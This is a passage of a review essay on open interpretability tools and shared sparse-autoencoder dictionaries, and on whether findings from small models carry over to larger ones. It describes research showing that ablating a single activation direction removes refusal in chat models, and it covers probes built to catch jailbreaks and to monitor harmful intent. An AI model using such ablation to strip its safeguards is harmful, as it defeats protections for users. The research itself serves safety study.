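Only studies of one model's own training history would have been impossible without released checkpoints and corpora, and there are few of these. Their answers help other developers only if those developers' models learn in similar ways, as the Tülu 3 result suggests for sycophancy. But a typical university group may be just as unable to do a study that needs $67,000 of training before it can begin.

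EleutherAI staff helped write the two early memorisation studies, the circuit study and *Deep Ignorance*. They could train models or knew the people who had, so these papers are weaker evidence of what outsiders gained. The sycophancy study is better evidence because researchers at Stanford and Columbia used files Ai2 had published to find an unintended effect of Ai2's training method.

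## Which findings about model internals relied on shared libraries and dictionaries?

TransformerLens saved researchers time on two well-known findings about model internals, but they could have made both without it. Released feature dictionaries mattered more. They helped researchers trace behaviours through whole models, and they allowed quick tests in which SAEs performed worse than much simpler methods. Three of those tests came out within eight months of the first Gemma Scope release.

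### How a small network learned to add

Some neural networks memorise their training examples and only much later begin to get unseen examples right, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues asked what changes inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of all possible pairs.

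The trained network turned out to represent numbers as angles. For a given frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, it calculates the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The score of each possible answer c is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies w, and it is highest when c is the right answer. The network used five frequencies, and removing the others did not hurt its performance. The team could then measure how far this method had developed at each point in training. The method developed steadily from about step 1,400, but performance on unseen pairs jumped only after about step 9,400, as the network lost its memorised answers. This offers some hope of detecting a capability before it shows up in tests, although the team had to understand the finished network before it could build the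 measure.

TransformerLens lists the study among research that involved the library and includes a demonstration notebook on the result. But a network this small trains quickly on one graphics processor, and Nanda's original notebook had its own transformer and hook code. The library mostly made the work easier for others to repeat.

### The direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how chat models refuse requests in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The access to model internals that allows this research also lets people weaken a model's safeguards.

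The team used TransformerLens for early exploration, then ran the main experiments with Hugging Face's library and PyTorch. TransformerLens probably helped the team find the effect faster, but only the open weights were essential. The team didn't need a feature dictionary either, because a difference between two averages was enough. This method later became one of the main competitors to SAEs.

### Circuits made of dictionary latents

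Knowing which attention heads matter, as in the Mary and John circuit, often doesn't reveal what information they carry. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents instead. They trained dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of Pythia 70M, with 32,768 latents in each. With nearly 600,000 latents to test, they estimated the effects of patching from gradients. The simplest version is

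effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here a is a latent's activation in each of two sentences, and m is a score such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "is" and "are". Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every latent at once. The team used a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two activations.

One test used phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors the nodes, because some of them are error nodes, each of which can carry a lot of information. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly disrupted the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes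 that circuits made of neurons have to be large.

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a biased classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The circuit contained 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, mostly by reading the texts that activated them. They switched off those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

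| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (50% is ideal) | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the team repaired it without any balanced examples. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well on this task, so the result, while still useful, is weaker evidence that the task required SAEs.

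The team trained its own dictionaries for Pythia and described this step as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. For the version published in 2025, it repeated the work on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries released by Gemma Scope, which removed the need to train its own.

### Open circuit tracing

Anthropic's open circuit-tracing tools, released in May 2025, depended even more on ready-made dictionaries, since they require a transcoder for every layer. One tutorial uses Gemma Scope's transcoders to trace how Gemma 2 2B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The resulting graph shows latents for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changes the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

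The release mainly saved labor rather than computing time. Training 26 transcoders with 16,384 latents each on 4 billion tokens would take about 150 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed, or $300. But a group would also have to choose the settings, handle a huge volume of activations and label the latents. Few groups would do this work just to look at one graph. Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia let a user start with the graph and then decide whether the question deserves more work.

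### What SAEBench compares

Developers had mostly judged new SAE designs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether better scores on this measure make an SAE more useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M and compared them on eight measures, including how well one latent detects a known concept and whether an edit changes only what it should. For example, a good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

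Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual reconstruction measures but best on five of the benchmark's eight measures at commonly used sparsity levels. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected the more useful design. But the benchmark can't show that SAEs are the right tool for a task, and Karvonen and colleagues note that other methods beat them on several of its tasks.

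A fair comparison of designs requires training them all in the same way, so this study could not rely on Gemma Scope alone. The team also tested Gemma Scope's dictionaries, but trained its own SAEs for the comparison. These SAEs then became a shared resource, and the probing study below used some of them to check whether newer designs had improved.

### Fine-tuning seen through Gemma Scope 2

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), independent researcher Ruhaan Chopra used Gemma Scope 2 to study what supervised fine-tuning changes inside a model. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and ran the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same released dictionaries. After training on a logical reasoning task, the activations in layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, where 1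 means that two vectors point the same way, but the latent strengths had a similarity of only 0.557.

The drop may be less dramatic than it looks, because small changes in the activation can cause large changes in the latents without much change in meaning. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 1.8 and its score falls from 1.85 to 1.75, its strength falls from 1.85 to zero. Applying random changes of the same size to the activation would show how much of the drop comes from the thresholds.

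Chopra also reports that training on refusals, unlike training on the other three tasks, affected early layers most, with 30 disrupted features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts represent only three flagged directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. That difference, found in a single model, is too little evidence to establish that safety training works differently from other training.

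The study used nine downloaded dictionaries and Neuronpedia's explanations of their latents. One person could have trained dictionaries for such a small model, but probably wouldn't have done so just to try out an idea. The release made an exploratory study like this much easier, but it did not supply the controls needed to interpret the results.

### Do SAE probes beat simple probes?

Researchers can train a probe (a simple classifier) on an SAE's latents instead of the raw activations. This should help when training examples are scarce or misleading. If a latent already represents the right concept, a probe that uses only a few latents is less likely to fit an accidental pattern.

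In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, on 113 classification datasets. They fitted the SAE probes to the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and the other methods to the raw activations. They used mainly Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

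With so many methods and datasets, SAE probes were bound to come out ahead sometimes by luck. The team therefore simulated a researcher who chooses the method that does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under normal conditions, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also brought no overall gain with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the style or language of the prompts changed.

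One latent, for the phrase "living room", almost perfectly separated English texts with the phrase from those without it, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. When the team translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French words. A user could not have predicted this from the latent's explanation, "mentions of living rooms".

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say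 that promising gains repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger alternative. They add that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation.

Gemma Scope made this evidence quicker to collect and more convincing. If the team had trained its own SAEs and got poor results, critics could have blamed the training. That objection is much weaker when the SAEs come from a large suite that an experienced laboratory trained at several widths and sparsity levels.

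### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had released Gemma Scope, reached a similar result. They tried to detect whether a user wanted Gemma 2 9B to help with something harmful, even if the model had been tricked into complying. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. The data also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as asking how many words were in it, on which a probe that responded only to alarming words would fail.

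A plain linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also found that the SAEs were discarding useful information. When it trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by the original Gemma Scope dictionaries instead of the real activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. So part of the problem was the dictionary itself rather than the choice of latents.

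Smith and colleagues suggest that a gap may remain because "harmful intent" depends on many concepts and on the labellers' values, so even a perfect dictionary might have no single latent for it. In hindsight, they were also unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly call probing an indirect measure of whether SAEs are useful. These caveats are reasonable, but they don't make an SAE the better choice for someone who has labelled examples and needs a detector. The linear probe's success was also good news for safety, because such probes need little enough compute to monitor a model while people use it.

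### Steering in AxBench

Steering should suit SAEs better, because each latent comes with a ready-made direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B from Neuronpedia's explanations of Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

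score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with any zero gets 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by filling the text with the concept until it stops making sense. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
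|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt (or asking a model to spot it) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its explanation | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

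The competing methods needed little data. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, which cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, or under a cent per concept. That makes a large dictionary hard to justify for someone who knows which concept they want.

The last two rows suggest that bad explanations were a large part of the detection problem. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of its explanation raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but this only matches a classifier that counts words (0.914), and it did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's explanations often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly accounts for SAEs' poor performance.

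Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels for Gemma Scope latents by matching them to the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. They removed latents that appeared to have little influence on the model's output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. For several forums, the latents steered the model about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

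This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested, but the comparison with LoRA is generous to the latents. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. Starting from the best matches also doesn't help a researcher who needs a latent for one particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used the same steering strength for every latent, but the AxBench paper describes choosing it separately for each concept, so this can't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with SAEs in products because they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is more useful in research for checking what a latent means.

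AxBench relied heavily on shared dictionaries and thousands of existing explanations, and it used pyvene to make the edits. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for the 27B model, but AxBench could not include that model because no public list of explanations existed.

### Good explanations for random networks

Developers often report how well a language model can explain an SAE's latents. If high scores mean that the SAE has found what the model learned, they should fall sharply for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by training SAEs on the finished models, on copies with randomised weights and on the step 0 checkpoints, saved before any training.

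The team scored a language model's explanations of the latents much as Gemma Scope 2's developers did. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

A random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "Paris" in a network that has learned nothing about Paris. The explanation "fires on the word Paris" is then correct and scores highly, but it reflects the text more than what the network has learned.

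Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the two cases. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in random networks. So SAEs picked up something that training had added, but the usual scores did not show it.

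The team relied on Pythia but trained its own SAEs instead of using a released dictionary. Anyone can randomise the weights of an open model, but the original untrained weights are available only because EleutherAI saved them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the warning about quality measures with a different kind of test. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

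### Finding problems nobody was looking for

In most of these tests, the researchers knew in advance what to look for. That favours methods trained on labelled examples, whereas an SAE can reveal something that nobody thought to label. For example, when Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in their data, one of the strongest responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They fixed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison, which helped both the linear probe and the SAE probes.

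Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that classified the texts well fired mainly on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the official labels. Three language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the official label for 25% of them. On sentences with wrong labels, this one latent was more accurate than logistic regression.

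The simpler method could find these problems too. The team ran the ordinary punctuation probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, saw that it responded most to punctuation, and reached the same conclusion. The team also used logistic regression to find mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found their own problem without SAEs if they'd had more time.

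SAEs still have a practical advantage here. A linear probe gives one direction that may mix several patterns, while a dictionary can list them separately, often with explanations already on Neuronpedia. If the question is about the data, the dictionary can come from a different model. A researcher can pass a dataset through Gemma 2, look for odd differences, clean the data and then use it with a larger model. Using a free dictionary this way makes sense, but training a new one for this purpose would rarely be worthwhile.

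### Why DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2

After their test, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Their reasons included their own result, other groups' negative findings on probing and steering, and known faults such as absorption. They still expected SAEs to help investigate strange behaviour, and they thought Matryoshka training had made real progress on one of the faults.

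The release of Gemma Scope 2 nine months later is consistent with this view, since a team can lose interest in designing new SAEs while other people still have good uses for existing ones. McDougall and colleagues say they were less excited about new SAE architectures but interested in tracing large circuits and debugging real failures. They cite a surge of work on multi-step behaviour and the quality of the open research that followed the first release. Gemma 3 is also more capable than Gemma 2, so it shows more of the behaviour that safety researchers want to explain. Google DeepMind says in its announcement that it still hopes the suite will be useful to the community.

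DeepMind also largely reused its earlier setup for dictionaries that cover a single layer, but the tools that span several layers needed a lot of new engineering. The suite's suggested projects include understanding jailbreaks, looking for hidden goals, and finding more tasks on which to test SAEs against simple alternatives.

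## Did easy access narrow what is studied, and do the results carry over?

Many of the findings described so far come from GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2. Critics worry that researchers study whatever the tools support, and so learn mostly about a few small, old models that pose no danger. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes a version of this complaint, pointing out that many studies look only at a model's next token, while models in practice write long answers. The paper accepts that simple set-ups are useful as controlled tests but warns that the results may not transfer to realistic ones.

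The critics could be partly right. The tools might have narrowed the research without making the results less general, or the results might fail to carry over for reasons unrelated to the tools.

### A count of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure how far interpretability research lags behind. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and excluded surveys, papers without experiments on models, papers that used only closed models, custom models or other architectures, and anything from before 2019. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model studied. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU.

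Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models came out during that period. In 2019–20 the median public model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The 60.6% figure is conservative because it counts only the largest model in each paper, so a paper with nine experiments on GPT-2 and one on Llama 70B counts as a Llama paper. The size comparison may exaggerate the gap because its public models come from a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, which probably leaves out many small releases.

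The works cited in one review are not a random sample, because a review that explains how transformers work inside will naturally cite the founding studies, most of which used small models. The team was also building a service for large models, so it had an interest in finding a gap. It didn't record which software each paper used, so the count cannot show that tools influenced anyone's choice. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026.

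### Would researchers have chosen small models anyway?

The size gap existed in 2019–20, before TransformerLens or nnsight, so these libraries cannot have created it. It could have grown since then simply because developers released larger models.

Hardware limits explain why few groups study models with more than 70 billion parameters, but not why so many chose models that scored under 40% on MMLU. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60%, and its roughly 14 gigabytes of weights fit on one good gaming GPU. Money still matters when an experiment needs thousands of runs or a new feature dictionary.

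Another reason to choose an old model is that other people have already studied it. Someone with a new method for finding circuits can test it on GPT-2 small and compare the result with circuits already found there. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to the white mice used in biology, and adds that a weak model may reveal preferences that would be hidden in a stronger one that memorises everything. The paper also says that experiments on GPT-2 "can be easily transferred to most LLMs", but it doesn't test this.

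Other kinds of AI research also lag behind the best available models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Most of this work needs no interpretability software. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available model on Epoch AI's capability index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. However, the gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a score on the index, so estimated test dates may account for part of the larger figure.

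Gringras and Salahshoor did not test what causes the lag. But if it also appears in research that doesn't depend on these libraries, slow publishing, cost and habit probably cause much of it in interpretability too. The tools must have had some influence, since TransformerLens was slow to add models early on and few models have good feature dictionaries. They seem more likely to have reinforced the preference for small models than to have created it.

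Ready-made dictionaries may also have led researchers to use sparse autoencoders where a simpler method would have worked, though the same dictionaries made it quick to discover that the simpler method was enough.

### Ten training runs of the same model

It makes sense to check whether a finding holds when the same model is trained again before testing it in a different model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five small Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, using a different random seed for each run. The seed changed the starting parameters and how the training text was divided into batches. The new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints and, with the original runs, give ten versions of each size.

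Overall accuracy was similar across most runs, but individual answers were not. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two models give the same answer, and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time. An explanation of why one run answers a question correctly may therefore not apply to another run, even if both get the same total score.

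In two of the ten 410M runs, the training loss spiked and the final scores were clearly lower. A researcher with only one run of each size could have mistaken such a failure for an effect of scale. The suite stops at 410M, so it is unknown whether these failures become more common in larger models.

PolyPythias did not test whether circuits recur, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) used its models to study a simple part of many circuits, attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared in every model size at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token.

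The heads' position was much less predictable. In the 14M model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott identified them only by where they attend, not by their effect on the model's output, so the study doesn't establish that they do the same job in each run. Still, the variation in position is a good reason not to expect a label like "head 9 of layer 9" to carry over to another model.

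*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) checked nine PolyPythias runs of the 160M model for a stage of training at which the model does worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The dip appeared in every run, so it is not an accident of one seed, but its size varied widely, with the lowest accuracy ranging from 14.7% to 36.3%. Replacing the repeated name with a different one reduced the dip in all nine runs.

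### Do findings hold in larger models?

The best evidence that circuits carry over comes from Tigges and colleagues, who found that Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same method for the Mary and John task, though larger models used more parts. The team left the 6.9B and 12B models out of the circuit search because of the computation it required. It also chose tasks that small models could do, which makes agreement across sizes more likely.

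Van der Wal and colleagues also found that seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, developed in similar ways across the five model sizes they studied. Average correlations between sizes ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the measure. Even the largest of these models is very small by current standards.

Components with the same function can have opposite effects on the answer in different models. Copy suppression heads make a word less likely when the model is about to repeat it. In GPT-2 small, they hurt performance on the Mary and John task by lowering the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they improve performance. Both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one.

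Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found much larger differences between Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Venkatesh used TransformerLens to switch off attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took, with each family's models in order of size.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
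|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | more than 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts known to the whole family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, whereas each head in Pythia has its own. Many recent models share keys and values to save memory, so if Venkatesh is right, some large models could be easier to analyse than small ones.

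Three problems make the numbers less convincing. Switching off one shared set of values in these Qwen models can affect six or seven heads, so the two columns may not be counts of the same thing. In the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing it could disrupt the model's processing of almost any text, but the control for the name task removed a head from the middle layers. A better control would be to test the model on unrelated text with the critical head removed. The two families also differ in training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the study can't isolate the effect of the attention design.

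Evidence from much larger models is sparse. Venkatesh describes the results of a 2023 study on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla as mixed, because standard methods worked but the team only partly understood what the parts they found were doing. The refusal direction is a clearer success. It appeared in open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some effects can't be found in small models. The link between term frequency and accuracy, for example, emerged only in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

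### Reasoning models, experts and hybrids

A finding can also fail to carry over to a different kind of model of the same size. The refusal result carries over only in part. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that in four reasoning models, a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly than in ordinary chat models.

Mixture-of-experts models make the results of activation patching harder to interpret. In each expert layer, a small network called a router chooses a few MLPs, or experts, to process each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that patching an activation can change which experts later layers choose. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be the information in the patch or the fact that different experts handled the token.

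A researcher could separate these effects by running the patch twice, once normally and once with every router forced to make the same choices as in the corrupted run:

effect through routing = effect with free routing − effect with fixed routing

If a patch scores 0.8 normally and 0.3 when the choice of experts is held fixed, 0.5 of the 0.8 depends on the change of experts. Making this comparison doubles the number of patched runs and requires a tool that can control the routers.

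The number of possible routes also makes circuits harder to find. A layer that picks two experts out of eight has 28 possible combinations, while one that picks eight out of 256, as in DeepSeek R1, has about 410 trillion.

However, individual neurons may be easier to understand in these models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that their neurons respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models do. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to explain when a router chooses each expert. The method worked less well on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b than on a smaller model, and the paper partly attributes this to the autoencoders learning worse dictionaries. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the dictionary's reconstruction was poorest, ordinary neurons predicted the routing better than the dictionary did. So a method may do poorly on a new model because the dictionary is poor,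 not because the method can't transfer.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, knowledge editing and some circuit methods, with varying success, to models that replace attention with a running memory, such as Mamba and RWKV. TransformerLens and nnsight already work with many of these models, as well as with mixtures of experts. Researchers mostly lack a known result to compare with, like the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, and a good selection of dictionaries.

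### How far the tools are from the strongest models

How far behind the tools are depends on what a researcher wants to do.

| What outsiders can do | Largest model with ready support | Model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Trace features with cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 |
| Use Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for every layer | Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 |
| Compare every stage of training | Olmo 3.1 32B | December 2025 |
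| Patch a hosted model through NDIF | DeepSeek R1, 671B | January 2025 |
| Read the residual stream on their own cluster with vLLM-Lens | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Early 2026 |

Kimi K2.5 has about 37 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B and about 1,000 times as many as Gemma 3 1B. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so the gap in computation is much smaller than the gap in memory. But Kimi is a mixture of experts, which uses routers to choose the experts for each token. Gemma 3 is an ordinary transformer without routers, so a dictionary study of it provides no evidence about them.

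In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described detailed methods as impractical for frontier models, noting that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of processor-hours. The most detailed tools are therefore the hardest to use on the models people most want to understand. None of these tools works on the strongest closed models unless the models' developers provide access.

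### Is it still worth studying small models?

Some checks that are practical on small models would take too long on large ones. For example, testing pairs of attention heads helps to expose backup heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs. At 0.07 seconds per test, the time that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured for the larger GPT2-XL, a researcher could test every pair in about 12 minutes. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads and 130 million pairs. Even at two seconds per test, roughly the time for the 70B model, testing them all would take more than eight years.

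Researchers can check everything in a network and still explain it incorrectly. Barez and colleagues describe tiny networks trained on group operations, which are abstract rules for combining elements, like addition on a clock. Researchers published an explanation in 2023, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third team showed in 2025 that both accounts had missed something. Still, the later teams found those gaps partly because the networks were so easy to study again.

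Shared models also make replication cheap. Trott ran the study of 36 Pythia models on a laptop. Training nine new 160M models would take about 5,800 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed, or about $11,500, and possibly twice that in practice. Few researchers would spend this much to check one effect. But all the PolyPythias share a training corpus and nearly the same design, so nine successful replications provide very little evidence that the effect holds in Qwen or Gemma.

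The most convincing defence of focusing on a few accessible models is that methods transfer better than particular findings do. Activation patching works on GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, even though it identifies different attention heads in each. Comparing average activations works on many chat models. Trott considers the objection that automated tools could soon analyse each new model from scratch, so nobody would need to generalise from old ones, but replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike. Coding agents have since made the objection stronger, but patching an enormous model still takes a lot of compute, and researchers still can't access the internals of closed models.

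On balance, small models are useful for developing methods and proposing explanations, but a result from one model family is weak evidence about another. The evidence on transfer is thinnest for safety-related behaviours, where alignment researchers need it most. Nearly all the tests involve names, facts or copied tokens, and Venkatesh leaves open whether circuits for deception would follow the same pattern. Refusal and sycophancy are among the few safety-related behaviours that researchers have traced in more than one family.

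Researchers who find something in GPT-2 could often check a newer model from another family the same afternoon, because patching every attention head of an 8-billion-parameter model takes only minutes on suitable hardware.
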